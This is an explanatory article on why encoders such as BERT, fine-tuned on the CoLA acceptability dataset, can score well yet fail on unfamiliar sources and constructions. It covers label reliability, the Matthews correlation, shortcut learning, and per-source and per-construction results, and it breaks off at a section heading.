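# Why an encoder fine-tuned on a small acceptability dataset can score well and still fail on new sentence types

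## Acceptability judgements, the CoLA dataset and fine-tuning

Acceptability classification is the task of deciding whether a sentence sounds possible to speakers of a language. English speakers accept "They can sing" but reject "many evidence was provided." Engineers often build a classifier for this task from a pretrained text encoder, a neural network such as BERT that has already learned from billions of words of text to turn a sentence into vectors (lists of numbers). They add a small output layer and train the network a little further on a few thousand sentences, each labelled acceptable or unacceptable. This further training is called fine-tuning.

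The resulting classifier may score well on new sentences that resemble its training examples and still fail on sentence types missing from them. Its designers want it to apply the intended criterion, which is to accept acceptable sentences and reject all others. Other rules can give almost the same answers on a limited set of examples, so a good score on similar sentences is not enough to tell which rule the network has learned. Much of the research on this problem uses a single English dataset, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA).

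### Acceptability and grammaticality

An acceptability judgement is a speaker's verdict that a sentence sounds possible or impossible in the language. Linguists put a star in front of the impossible ones. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018), in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, the paper that introduced CoLA, give this pair:

- What did Betsy paint a picture of?
- \*What was a picture of painted by Betsy?

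Native speakers of English can tell acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones without any training in grammar. Syntacticians have treated these judgements as their main evidence since the 1950s, when Noam Chomsky proposed that an adequate grammar of a language should generate all the strings its speakers accept and no others.

Grammaticality differs from acceptability, although many authors use the two words interchangeably. A sentence is grammatical if it conforms to the rules of a grammar. Nobody can observe that directly, so speakers' verdicts serve as evidence for it. But speakers reject some grammatical sentences and accept some ungrammatical ones. Juzek (2025), in *The Syntactic Acceptability Dataset (Preview)*, cites the classic example "The rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt". Most theories of syntax count it as grammatical (the dog chased the cat, the cat killed the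 rat, the rat ate the malt), yet many speakers reject it because three unfinished clauses are too much to hold in memory. Leivada and Westergaard (2020), in *Acceptable Ungrammatical Sentences, Unacceptable Grammatical Sentences*, discuss "\*More people have been to Russia than I have", which people rate highly even though the first half requires a comparison between two groups and the second half supplies no second group. Verdicts also vary with how plausible the described event is and how easy it is to picture, as *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) notes.

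Neither acceptability nor grammaticality is the same as likelihood. Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" was very improbable when he wrote it, but it is grammatical. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) shows the same mismatch in GPT-2, which assigns a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "\*The moon emerge". This fits the fact that people seldom mention several moons. The distinction matters for encoders too, because they learn most of what they know about English by predicting words in text, where likelihood and grammar are mixed together.

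### What CoLA contains

Native speakers hardly ever write unacceptable sentences, so ordinary text contains too few of them to build a dataset. Some earlier researchers created errors artificially, for instance by deleting words or by translating sentences into another language and back. Warstadt and colleagues instead used linguistics publications, in which linguists invent example sentences and mark the unacceptable ones with an asterisk. CoLA contains 10,657 such sentences from 23 publications published between 1967 and 2013, including textbooks, journal articles, a handbook and a dissertation. About 70% are labelled acceptable. Linguists design examples to isolate one contrast, so an unacceptable sentence in CoLA tends to be very similar to an acceptable one and to be unacceptable for a single identifiable reason. Many of these contrasts are subtle. For example, CoLA labels "The men would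 have been all working" acceptable and "\*Usually, any lion is majestic" unacceptable.

Not every starred example suits a yes-or-no classifier. Warstadt and colleagues kept three kinds of violation and left out four.

| Kind of violation | Example | In CoLA? |
|---|---|---|
| Morphological | \*Maryann should leaving. | Yes |
| Syntactic | \*What did Bill buy potatoes and? | Yes |
| Semantic | \*Kim persuaded it to rain. | Yes |
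| Pragmatic anomaly | \*Bill fell off the ladder in an hour. | No |
| Unavailable meaning | \*He loves John. (meaning: John loves himself) | No |
| Prescriptive rule | Prepositions are good to end sentences with. | No |
| Invented word | \*This train is arrivable. | No |

CoLA excludes four kinds of example, each for a different reason. Recognising a pragmatic anomaly requires knowledge of the world, such as how long a fall lasts. "He loves John" is unacceptable only if "he" refers to John, and the classifier's input has no way to specify that reading. Children learn prescriptive rules at school, not as part of their native grammar. Invented words were outside the vocabularies of the word-level networks of the time.

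Warstadt and colleagues also edited the examples by hand. They replaced rare words ("unscrews" became "detaches"), expanded fragments into whole sentences, and split examples with optional parts, so that "Betsy buttered (\*at) the toast" became one acceptable and one unacceptable sentence. Fewer than 3% of the examples originally had an in-between mark. They dropped those with a single question mark and counted those with two as unacceptable.

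CoLA is useful for studying generalisation because of how its data is divided. Seventeen of the publications form the in-domain part, with 8,551 sentences for training, 527 for development (used to choose settings) and 530 for the final test. The other six form the out-of-domain part, with 516 development sentences, 533 test sentences and no training sentences. A classifier that has only memorised its training sentences should fail on both tests, while one that has adapted to the topics and style of the 17 sources should do well on the in-domain test and worse on the out-of-domain test.

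The split between in-domain and out-of-domain sentences is by publication, however, and only loosely by sentence type. Five of the six held-out sources are specialised articles, on topics such as sluicing ("someone left, but I don't know who") and gapping ("Kim ordered tea and Lee coffee"). The sixth is a general syntax textbook that supplies 460 of the 1,049 out-of-domain sentences, and the training material includes several textbooks of that kind. The in-domain part is also uneven, with 46% of it coming from three works: a textbook by Kim and Sells, Levin's reference work on English verbs, and Ross's dissertation on question-like structures.

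Many published CoLA scores do not separate in-domain from out-of-domain results. The download supplies the two sets of development sentences as separate files but withholds the labels of the 1,063 test sentences, according to its accompanying notes (Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, 2018, *The Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability*). *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) made CoLA one of nine tasks in a benchmark for language understanding and reports one score for the two test sections together. Other researchers skip the private test set, as in *EmbBERT* (2025), which uses the public development data instead. Two "CoLA scores" may therefore refer to different sentences, and in the GLUE version a strong result on sentences from familiar sources can offset a weak one on the rest. CoLA is still used for fine-tuning, for example in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse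 Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), and *DaLA* (2025) offers a new acceptability dataset for Danish.

### The reliability of the labels

A CoLA label usually records one author's judgement, and other speakers do not always agree with it. Warstadt and colleagues asked five linguistics doctoral students, all native speakers of English, to judge 200 sentences, half in-domain and half out-of-domain. On average, a student agreed with the label 86.1% of the time, and the students' majority verdict contradicted 13% of the labels. Warstadt and colleagues attribute one or two percentage points of this 13% to scanning errors, where the software garbled a sentence or dropped the star marking it as unacceptable, and the rest to missing context or dialect differences. The students agreed with their own majority 93% of the time. This figure is inflated because each student's vote counts towards the majority,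 but the gap between it and 86.1% still suggests that a good part of the disagreement is between the students and the published labels, not among the students.

Juzek's larger study found nearly the same rate with ordinary speakers. It took 500 random sentences from CoLA and 500 from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*, and native speakers of American English rated them on a scale from 1 to 7, with more than 30 ratings per sentence on average. When the scale was split in the middle, the speakers' ratings matched the published label for 85.8% of the CoLA sentences. Over all 1,000 sentences, the match was much better for those that the linguists had accepted (89.3%) than for those they had starred (69.6%). "\*John perfectly rolled the ball" is starred in the literature but got an average rating of 6.22. The average rating was between 2.5 and 5.5 for 42.6% of the sentences, so a yes-or-no label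 often hides differences of degree.

For this reason Juzek holds that CoLA records grammaticality, as experts see it, and not acceptability in the strict sense. Warstadt and colleagues call it acceptability because the labels rest on the introspection of the linguists who published the sentences, or of speakers they consulted. The dispute is partly about terminology, but it also matters in practice because the labels are a somewhat noisy stand-in for the intended criterion. The noise is probably greatest among the unacceptable sentences. A classifier that agreed with the labels far more often than the students did would probably be matching the tastes of particular linguists as well as the facts of English.

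### Fine-tuning step by step

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) sets out the procedure that most later work follows. Before any fine-tuning, BERT is pretrained on 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. The training program hides or alters some words, and the network learns to recover the originals from the context on both sides. It also learns to tell whether one passage follows another. Pretraining uses no acceptability labels. The smaller of the two original versions has about 110 million weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes.

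To classify a sentence, a program first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000, and puts a special classification token at the front. Each token enters the network as a vector that combines its identity with its position. The vectors then pass through 12 layers, each of which updates every token's vector with information from all the other tokens, to its left and right. The last layer produces a vector of 768 numbers for each token. The vector at the front token, which Devlin and colleagues call $C$, represents the whole sentence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to fast classifiers, describes the same procedure.

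Fine-tuning adds one new part, an output layer with a weight matrix $W$ of two rows, one for each label. Multiplying $C$ by each row gives two scores, $z_a$ for acceptable and $z_u$ for unacceptable. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p(\text{acceptable}) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{e^{z_a}+e^{z_u}}$$

With invented scores of 2.0 for "acceptable" and 0.5 for "unacceptable", the probability of "acceptable" is about 0.82, and the classifier accepts the sentence. Training compares this probability with the label using the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct label. If the label is "acceptable", the loss is about 0.20. If it is "unacceptable", the loss is about 1.70, so a confident mistake produces a much larger loss than a correct answer.

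The training program then works backwards through the network, computes how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. This updates all 110 million weights of the encoder as well as the 1,536 weights of the new output layer. Devlin and colleagues processed 32 sentences at a time and went through the training data three times, which for CoLA makes roughly 800 updates. They chose the step size by the result on the development data. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) write in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, that reasonable performance typically needs only minimal changes to the pretrained weights, often in the last few layers alone. A fine-tuned classifier thus relies heavily on what the encoder learned during pretraining.

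The training labels mark whether a sentence is acceptable but not why, and the loss depends only on the probability the network gives to the correct label. A network that rejects "\*Maryann should leaving" because of the verb form therefore gets the same loss as one that rejects it, with equal confidence, because of some accidental property of the sentence.

### Distribution shift, spurious cues and shortcuts

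A distribution shift is a difference between the kinds of sentence in the training data and the kinds the classifier is later used on. CoLA's out-of-domain sentences are a built-in example, since they come from different authors than the training sentences, with different interests.

A spurious cue is a property that correlates with the label in the training data but does not itself make a sentence acceptable or unacceptable. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) formally defines a correlation as spurious if it is between the label and features that are irrelevant to solving the task in the intended way, even if the correlation is perfect. In its main example, photographs of waterbirds mostly show water in the background, but a landbird in front of a lake is still a landbird. Some spurious cues exist in the world at large, and others come from how the data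 was collected.

CoLA can contain the second sort. Of the sentences from Miller's textbook, 84.5% are acceptable, compared with 59.2% of those from an article by Culicover and Jackendoff on comparatives such as "the more you read, the more you know". If most training sentences of that form came from the article, they would be labelled unacceptable more often than the average sentence, although many of them are acceptable. These percentages show that a collection of examples can easily contain such hints, but not that any network uses this one.

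Researchers use "spurious" in different senses. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) reviewed 49 papers and found that some use the word for a correlation that is irrelevant to the task, and others for one that fails on new data, that a human would not use, or that does harm. The first sense is the useful one for acceptability, because a cue can be irrelevant to the criterion before anyone finds data on which it fails.

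A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious cue and works only while that cue predicts the label. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrate one with a toy experiment in which they trained a small network to tell images of stars from images of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to chance when the shapes changed places, because it had learned to classify them by location. The first test could not have revealed this, since shape and location give the same answers under the original arrangement.

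### Accuracy and the Matthews correlation

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is a poor measure for data like CoLA. With 70% of the sentences acceptable, a program that accepts everything is right 70% of the time and knows nothing about English. Warstadt and colleagues therefore score classifiers by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between predicted and true labels. Let TP be the number of acceptable sentences that the classifier accepts, FN the acceptable ones it rejects, TN the unacceptable ones it rejects and FP the unacceptable ones it accepts. Then

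$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient is 1 if every answer is right and -1 if every answer is wrong. Coin-tossing gives 0 on average. For a classifier that accepts everything, the formula gives zero divided by zero, and Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC)*, show by a limiting argument that 0 is the sensible value in that case too. They recommend the measure because it is high only when a classifier does well on both classes.

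Take an invented test of 700 acceptable and 300 unacceptable sentences. A classifier accepts 665 of the first group and 140 of the second.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 700 acceptable | 665 (TP) | 35 (FN) |
| 300 unacceptable | 140 (FP) | 160 (TN) |

The classifier's accuracy is (665 + 160) / 1,000, or 82.5%. The numerator of its MCC is 665 × 160 − 140 × 35 = 101,500, and the denominator is the square root of 805 × 700 × 300 × 195, about 181,600, which gives an MCC of about 0.56. The MCC is lower because the errors are uneven, with the classifier accepting 47% of the unacceptable sentences but rejecting only 5% of the acceptable ones. Neither figure shows which 140 unacceptable sentences it accepted. They might be random, or they might include every sentence with one particular kind of violation.

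Juzek fine-tuned BERT on most of the 1,000 sentences and tested it on the remaining 150. When trained on the linguists' labels, BERT accepted every test sentence, which gave it an accuracy of 70% and an MCC of 0. Training on labels from the crowd's ratings raised its accuracy to 83% and its MCC, calculated from the counts, to about 0.56. But it still accepted 21 of the 44 test sentences that the crowd had found unacceptable.

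## How performance changes on new sources and sentence types

Classifiers trained on CoLA usually score lower on sentences from publications that were not used in training. For BERT and similar encoders, MCC drops by only 0.03 to 0.07 on average in the English experiments described below, but results vary much more between individual sources. One fine-tuned BERT did better on a new textbook than on the sources used in its training, but little better than chance on an article about a single unusual construction.

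### New words, new sources and new constructions

A test sentence can be new to a classifier because of its words, its source or its construction. Suppose the training data contains "Kim saw the dog". "Kim saw the walrus" adds a new word but no new structure. "Lee saw the dog", from a textbook outside the training data, is new in almost nothing but its source. "Kim saw someone, but I don't know who" uses common words in a new construction, in which most of the last clause is missing.

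CoLA hardly tests new words. Warstadt and colleagues limited its vocabulary to the 100,000 most frequent words in the British National Corpus. *QFrCoLA* (2025), a paper on a similar dataset for Quebec French, reports 5,778 different words in CoLA's training sentences and 6,097 once both development sets are added. The 1,043 development sentences therefore add only 319 new words, most of which probably appeared in BERT's pretraining data.

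The out-of-domain part of CoLA takes its sentences from new sources, but only some of the constructions are new. The new sources, above all the general syntax textbook, cover many of the same rules as the training sources. Even the article on passives overlaps with the training part, where Levin's reference work on verbs also deals with changes to a verb's arguments. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) therefore overstates what the test shows when it says that a model that does well must have a "general ability to recognize unacceptable English sentences", and not just knowledge of the rules described in the training sources. AlMarri (2026), in *Zero-Dimensional Attention Topology for Linguistic Acceptability*, also found that 12 of the 516 out-of-domain development sentences appear in the training data.

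### Recurrent networks in 2018

The first CoLA results came from recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. Warstadt and colleagues trained their best one in two stages. They first trained an encoder to tell real British National Corpus sentences from fakes, which they made with a language model or by shuffling some words in real sentences. They then froze the encoder and trained a small classifier on its outputs for CoLA sentences. The table gives the MCC of the best run for each of several designs. GloVe is a published set of word vectors computed from a far larger body of text.

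| Classifier | Trained on CoLA labels? | In-domain | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best network | Yes | 0.341 | 0.281 |
| Same design with GloVe vectors | Yes | 0.300 | 0.135 |
| Network without the real-or-fake stage | Yes | 0.278 | 0.155 |
| Real-or-fake network with GloVe vectors | No | 0.302 | 0.063 |
| Language model with a cut-off score | For the cut-off only | 0.253 | 0.238 |
| Majority of five students | No | 0.695 | 0.815 |

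The best network scored 0.06 lower on the new sources, while the linguistics students scored 0.12 higher. The students judged only 100 sentences from each part, so a few answers account for their gain, and it may be due to chance. Still, their scores give no sign that the new sources are harder for people.

Warstadt and colleagues conclude that the networks had specialised in the phenomena of the training set. The language model's result supports this conclusion. It learned only from ordinary text, used CoLA's labels only to set the cut-off between acceptable and unacceptable, and scored nearly the same on the in-domain and out-of-domain parts. The result for the real-or-fake network with GloVe vectors is harder to reconcile with the conclusion, because that network didn't learn from CoLA labels either and still fell from 0.302 to 0.063. Some of the drop may therefore come from the particular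 sentences in the out-of-domain part, or from luck in single runs, rather than from learning the training sources too closely.

### Other ways of dividing CoLA

Warstadt and colleagues split CoLA in five other ways to test whether the drop depended on which six publications they had held out. For each split, they picked publications at random until the held-out part exceeded 750 sentences, then trained the classifier 20 times on the rest. The table gives average MCCs.

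| Held-out publications | In-domain | Out-of-domain | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original split: a textbook and five articles | 0.348 | 0.223 | −0.125 |
| A handbook and an article on comparatives | 0.357 | 0.195 | −0.162 |
| Six specialised articles | 0.319 | 0.188 | −0.131 |
| A textbook and articles on modality and coordination | 0.333 | 0.284 | −0.049 |
| A textbook and articles on movement and comparatives | 0.243 | 0.267 | +0.024 |
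| A textbook, a handbook and an article on comparatives | 0.349 | 0.285 | −0.064 |

Scores drop on held-out publications, but the size of the drop depends heavily on which publications are held out. The drop averages about 0.08 across the five new splits, which is smaller than in the original split. In the one new split where the model scored higher on the held-out publications, its out-of-domain score was typical, but its in-domain score was unusually low.

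The drops in the table also fit the distinction between sources and constructions. The two new splits without a held-out textbook have the largest drops, and the three with one have small drops or none. A textbook covers standard topics that the remaining textbooks also cover, so holding it out removes a source without removing many constructions. Six splits are too few to establish this, and the original split fits less well because its score fell by 0.125 even though it held out a textbook. But later results for BERT also support this explanation.

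### Fine-tuned encoders on English sentences

BERT and its successors scored far higher than the recurrent networks, but each still did worse on new sources than on familiar ones. Two of the papers with separate scores are mainly about the internal attention patterns of encoders and report ordinary fine-tuning as a baseline. They are *Acceptability Judgements via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps* (Cherniavskii, Tulchinskii and colleagues, 2022) and *Can BERT eat RuCoLA?* (Proskurina, Piontkovskaya and Artemova, 2023). *RuCoLA* (Mikhailov, Shamardina and colleagues, 2022) tested encoders pretrained on many languages. RoBERTa is a successor to BERT that was pretrained for longer, and XLM-R is its multilingual relative.

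| Encoder | Measured by | Test sentences | In-domain MCC | Out-of-domain MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (base) | Cherniavskii and colleagues | Development | 0.580 | 0.536 |
| BERT (base) | Proskurina and colleagues | Development | 0.634 | 0.561 |
| BERT (base) | AlMarri | Development, without duplicates | 0.599 | 0.545 |
| RoBERTa (large) | Proskurina and colleagues | Development | 0.692 | 0.637 |
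| XLM-R (base) | Cherniavskii and colleagues | Development | 0.517 | 0.489 |
| XLM-R (base) | Mikhailov and colleagues | Private test | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| XLM-R (large) | Mikhailov and colleagues | Private test | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Multilingual BERT | Mikhailov and colleagues | Private test | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| RemBERT | Mikhailov and colleagues | Private test | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Researchers often choose training settings by the score on development sentences, which can inflate the in-domain result. The figures from Mikhailov and colleagues are the most trustworthy here because they come from test sentences with hidden labels and are averages over ten training runs. All four of their encoders scored 0.04 to 0.06 lower on the new sources.

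A drop of that size is hard to measure in a single run. Proskurina and colleagues tested their BERT on both halves of the out-of-domain part, which come from the same six publications. It scored 0.561 on one half and 0.509 on the other, a difference about as large as the usual drop from old sources to new ones.

RoBERTa's drop on new sources looks larger when compared with human performance. On familiar sources, RoBERTa scored 0.692 and the students' majority verdict scored 0.695, which is practically the same. On new sources, RoBERTa scored 0.637 and the students 0.815. The comparison is rough because the students judged only a sample of the sentences, but a reader who saw only the scores on familiar sources would conclude that RoBERTa had reached human level on CoLA.

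When BERT was tested on sentences from new sources, nearly all of its extra mistakes were unacceptable sentences that it labeled acceptable. Based on AlMarri's counts, it wrongly accepted 41% of the unacceptable sentences from new sources, compared with 34% of those from familiar sources. It wrongly rejected about 9% of the acceptable sentences from both groups of sources.

Proskurina and colleagues show which violations these tend to be. They sorted the unacceptable development sentences into four kinds and measured recall, here the percentage of each kind that the classifier rejected.

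| Kind of violation | BERT, in-domain | BERT, out-of-domain | RoBERTa, in-domain | RoBERTa, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra or missing word | 65.0 | 72.0 | 72.5 | 76.0 |
| Inflection or agreement | 69.0 | 69.7 | 88.9 | 87.9 |
| Meaning | 72.2 | 53.8 | 75.9 | 76.9 |
| All others, mainly syntactic | 61.2 | 50.0 | 64.7 | 56.2 |

Both encoders recognised missing words and wrong inflections about as well in new publications as in old ones. These errors look much the same whoever writes the example. The losses common to both encoders are in the last row, which covers the violations of sentence structure that specialised syntax articles discuss. BERT's steep fall on violations of meaning deserves little weight, because the two development sets together contain only 31 such sentences.

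Linguistics publications are fairly similar to one another, so CoLA's own split does not test performance on more distant sources. *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested models fine-tuned on CoLA on 304,277 items from a grammar test, and did the same for seven other language tasks, each with its own distant test data. Averaged across the tasks, all the pretrained models it fine-tuned scored lower on the distant data, losing about 20% of their score on average. Most of that evidence concerns other tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, so the average does not show how much scores fell on acceptability.

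### Large differences between the new sources

AlMarri also scored BERT separately on each of the six out-of-domain publications. These six scores differ from one another far more than the two overall scores do.

| Topic of the publication | Sentences | MCC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| General syntax textbook | 210 | 0.711 | 88.1% |
| Passives | 32 | 0.663 | 84.4% |
| Relative clauses | 55 | 0.607 | 81.8% |
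| Predication | 82 | 0.565 | 82.9% |
| Gapping | 42 | 0.291 | 69.0% |
| Sluicing | 76 | 0.104 | 64.5% |

BERT did better on the new textbook than on the familiar sources, where it had an MCC of 0.599 and an accuracy of 83.5%. Its accuracy on the sluicing article was about 67%, which is what a program would get by accepting every sentence, since 67% of that article's sentences in CoLA are acceptable.

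Gapping and sluicing are both forms of ellipsis, in which the speaker leaves out words that the listener can recover. The two articles on them supply 24% of the sentences and 40 of BERT's 94 errors. Without them, its accuracy on the new sources would be 85.8%, higher than on the old ones. For this particular BERT, the difficulty was concentrated in these two articles on ellipsis rather than arising from new publications in general.

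A classifier could plausibly fail on sentences with ellipsis. CoLA's development set contains the unacceptable sentence "\*I know that Meg's attracted to Harry, but they don't know who." To see the problem, a reader has to restore the missing clause ("who Meg's attracted to") and notice that the first half already names that person. The sentence would be fine if the first half said "attracted to someone". A rule that checks only word forms and the order of neighbouring words would accept both versions.

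These figures are limited because they come from one BERT model trained for a single pass through the data, and the gapping article contributes only 42 sentences. The judgements in the ellipsis articles may also simply be more disputable than those in a textbook, but nobody has reported how well people agree with the labels for each publication.

AlMarri's uncertainty estimates show how much the out-of-domain score depends on the choice of publications. One method randomly resamples the test sentences with replacement thousands of times and recalculates the MCC each time. In 95% of these samples, the out-of-domain score was between 0.464 and 0.623. Resampling whole publications instead widened the range to between 0.290 and 0.673. This second range is a rough estimate because there are only six publications, but it is more relevant for predicting how BERT would do on a new linguistics article,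 and it includes both a severe failure and no loss.

### Russian sentences written by machines

*RuCoLA*, the Russian counterpart of CoLA, differs from CoLA because its out-of-domain sentences are machine-generated. Of its 13,445 sentences, 9,837 are in-domain and come from linguistics publications and school grammar exams. The other 3,608 are the output of nine translation and paraphrasing programs. Mikhailov and colleagues took the in-domain labels from the publications but had crowd workers label the machine-generated sentences. Besides faults of syntax, word form and meaning, these sentences contain what the paper calls hallucinations, such as nonsense and pointless repetition ("It is my family my family"), which do not occur in the training sentences. The source, the labellers and the kinds of violation therefore all change at once between the two parts.

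The MCCs are averages over ten training runs.

| Classifier | In-domain | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|
| Russian RoBERTa (large) | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Russian BERT | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| RemBERT | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Russian T5 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| XLM-R (base) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Students of linguistics and philology | 0.57 | 0.67 |

The scores of the three best encoders did not drop. Proskurina and colleagues found the same on the development sentences, where Russian BERT scored 0.420 and 0.438 on the two parts and Russian RoBERTa scored 0.530 on both. Taken alone, these scores suggest that the encoders performed well despite a large distribution shift.

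The students scored 0.10 higher on the machine-made sentences, while Russian RoBERTa's score stayed about the same, so their lead over it grew from 0.04 to 0.14. This suggests that the machine-made sentences were easier to judge, partly because they contain a different mix of violations. Faults of meaning make up 40% of the unacceptable in-domain sentences but only 12% of the unacceptable machine-made ones, more than a third of which are hallucinations. Russian RoBERTa rejected only 37% of the faults of meaning but 63% of the hallucinations. The machine-made part therefore replaced many violations that were hard for the model with easier ones, which can hide a loss elsewhere. A steady score across two test sets is weak evidence that a model generalizes unless the sentences are equally difficult, and the simplest way to check that is to have people judge both sets.

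*RuCoLA* also shows that an unseen kind of violation can be easier to detect than a familiar one. Russian RoBERTa missed most semantic violations, even though its training data contained many of them, but it caught most hallucinations without having been trained on any labelled examples. Proskurina and colleagues conclude from their own breakdown that encoders "do not generalize well to unseen unacceptable phenomena", but their English figures for syntactic violations fit that conclusion better than their Russian ones. Russian BERT rejected 56% of syntactic violations from familiar sources and 55% of those in machine-generated sentences. It rejected 26% of semantic violations in machine-generated sentences, but it was already weak on familiar sources, where it rejected 24%.

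### Results by construction

Scores by source give only indirect evidence of which constructions cause trouble. To study this directly, Warstadt and Bowman (2019) annotated all 1,043 development sentences for 13 classes of construction in *Linguistic Analysis of Pretrained Sentence Encoders with Acceptability Judgments*. The classes overlap, and the average sentence belongs to about three.

| Class | Sentences | Example |
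|---|---|---|
| Simple | 87 | Bo ate an apple. |
| Predicates | 256 | Bo is awake. |
| Adjuncts (optional modifiers) | 226 | Bo sang with Jo. |
| Argument types | 428 | I gave a book to Bo. |
| Argument alternations | 421 | I baked Bo a cake. |
| Binding (pronouns and reflexives) | 121 | Bo loves himself. |
| Questions and relative clauses | 222 | I know who you are. |
| Complement clauses | 190 | I think Bo's crazy. |
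| Auxiliaries | 340 | I can win. |
| Infinitive phrases | 170 | Bo wants to win. |
| Complex nouns and adjectives | 278 | Bo is fond of Mo. |
| Sentence-level syntax (coordination, ellipsis and others) | 286 | Apparently, it's raining. |
| Determiners | 178 | two of the boys |

They compared the recurrent network from the CoLA paper with two encoders that were new at the time, GPT, an early OpenAI model that reads text from left to right, and the large version of BERT. On CoLA's test sentences, the average MCC was 0.320 for the recurrent network, 0.528 for GPT and 0.582 for BERT. The BERT average leaves out the 5 training runs, out of 20, that ended with an MCC of 0.

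BERT and GPT improved most over the older network on sentences with long-distance dependencies, in which two related words are far apart, such as reflexives ("Bo tries to love himself") and displaced phrases ("Bo practiced on the train an important presentation"). They did no better than the older network on sentences with adjuncts. All three models did best on simple sentences, and each scored slightly below its own average on unusual argument structures, such as passives and verbs with two objects.

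Questions and relative clauses stayed hard even for BERT. In "What do you think I ate?", "what" is the object of "ate", and a classifier has to connect the two words across the sentence to see that nothing is missing. Embedded clauses without such a connection ("I think Bo's crazy") were easier, so embedding by itself was probably not the main obstacle. The scores of BERT and GPT also fell steadily as sentences got longer, with some exceptions at the extremes. Cherniavskii and colleagues later repeated the breakdown with XLM-R and the smaller BERT and got a similar ranking, with high scores for simple sentences and argument structure and moderate ones for questions.

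Warstadt and Bowman suggest that the gains on long-distance dependencies come partly from attention, the mechanism by which BERT and GPT relate each word directly to every other word available to it. Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention, because BERT and GPT also had different pretraining, and fine-tuning adjusted all their weights while the older encoder stayed frozen. *Pretraining Without Attention* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to doubt the suggestion, because its encoder beat BERT in 9 of the 13 classes without using attention. That encoder is the same size as BERT but passes information along the sentence in sequence.

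The annotation records which constructions a sentence contains, but not which one makes it unacceptable. A low score for questions could therefore come from something else that questions tend to include, such as auxiliaries. The effect of a construction is also hard to separate from the effect of its source. Embedded questions and ellipsis often occur together in the development set, and Warstadt and Bowman trace this largely to the sluicing article, the one on which AlMarri's BERT did worst. The breakdown doesn't specifically test new constructions either, because it pools both development sets and most of its classes are common in the training data too. It is mainly useful for showing how much each construction can affect a CoLA score. Each of the two argument classes covers about 40% of the sentences, so a classifier that handles verbs and their arguments well can score well overall even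 if it is weak on questions.

### Small tests of a single contrast

A cleaner way to study one construction is to generate sentences that differ only in the relevant respect. Warstadt and colleagues did this in 2018 for several basic contrasts, using short sentences and common words:

- Word order: "Bo read the book" against four scrambled versions, such as "\*Bo the book read". There are 100 combinations of subject, verb and object.
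- Verb alternation: "Kelly popped the bubble" and "The bubble popped" are both fine, but "Kelly blew the bubble" has no counterpart "\*The bubble blew". The set has 91 pairs of verb and object, of which 36 allow the second form.
- Subject-verb agreement: "My friend has to go" against "\*My friend have to go", with 13 subjects and 13 verbs in all combinations.
- Reflexives: "I amused myself" against "\*I amused herself" and the like, 144 sentences in all.

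Warstadt and colleagues expected most people to get every answer right, though they did not test this. The recurrent networks' MCCs ranged from nearly perfect to no better than chance.

| Contrast | Network with the best CoLA score | Same design with GloVe vectors | Language model with a cut-off score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word order | 0.650 | 0.988 | 0.801 |
| Verb alternation | 0.449 | 0.614 | 0.270 |
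| Subject-verb agreement | 0.302 | 0.277 | 0.599 |
| Reflexives | −0.020 | 0.150 | 0.152 |

The network that scored highest on CoLA overall did no better than chance on reflexives, and it was not the best of the three on any of these contrasts. Its failures do not involve rare words or unusual grammar. Warstadt and colleagues suspect that CoLA contains too few relevant examples, since only about 6% of its sentences contain a word-form violation. The comparison with the language model supports this explanation. Training on CoLA was associated with better results on verb alternations, which linguists discuss at length and which appear often in CoLA. On agreement, the language model scored about twice as high as either CoLA-trained network in the table, so ordinary text contains a good deal of information about agreement that these classifiers did not use.

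Warstadt, Cao and colleagues (2019) ran a much larger test of one phenomenon on BERT in *Investigating BERT's Knowledge of Language*. Words like "any" and "ever" need a suitable environment, such as a negation: "Mary hasn't eaten any cookies" is acceptable, but "\*Mary has eaten any cookies" is not. They generated 136,000 sentences covering nine such environments, including questions, conditionals and "only", and arranged many of them in minimal pairs, which are two nearly identical sentences of which one is acceptable. BERT classifiers did well in all nine environments when they only had to give the acceptable sentence the higher score, but their success varied between environments when they had to label both sentences correctly. A classifier can rank the two sentences correctly and still accept both if both scores are above its cut-off.

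## Different rules that fit the same training sentences

CoLA has 8,551 training sentences, while the number of possible English sentences is unlimited. Two rules can therefore assign the same labels throughout the training set but different labels to countless other sentences. This is usually called underdetermination, because the evidence doesn't settle which rule is right. Adding more sentences of the same kinds helps less than one might expect, because rules that assign the same labels to the existing sentences will mostly do so for the new ones.

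### Equal loss, different rules

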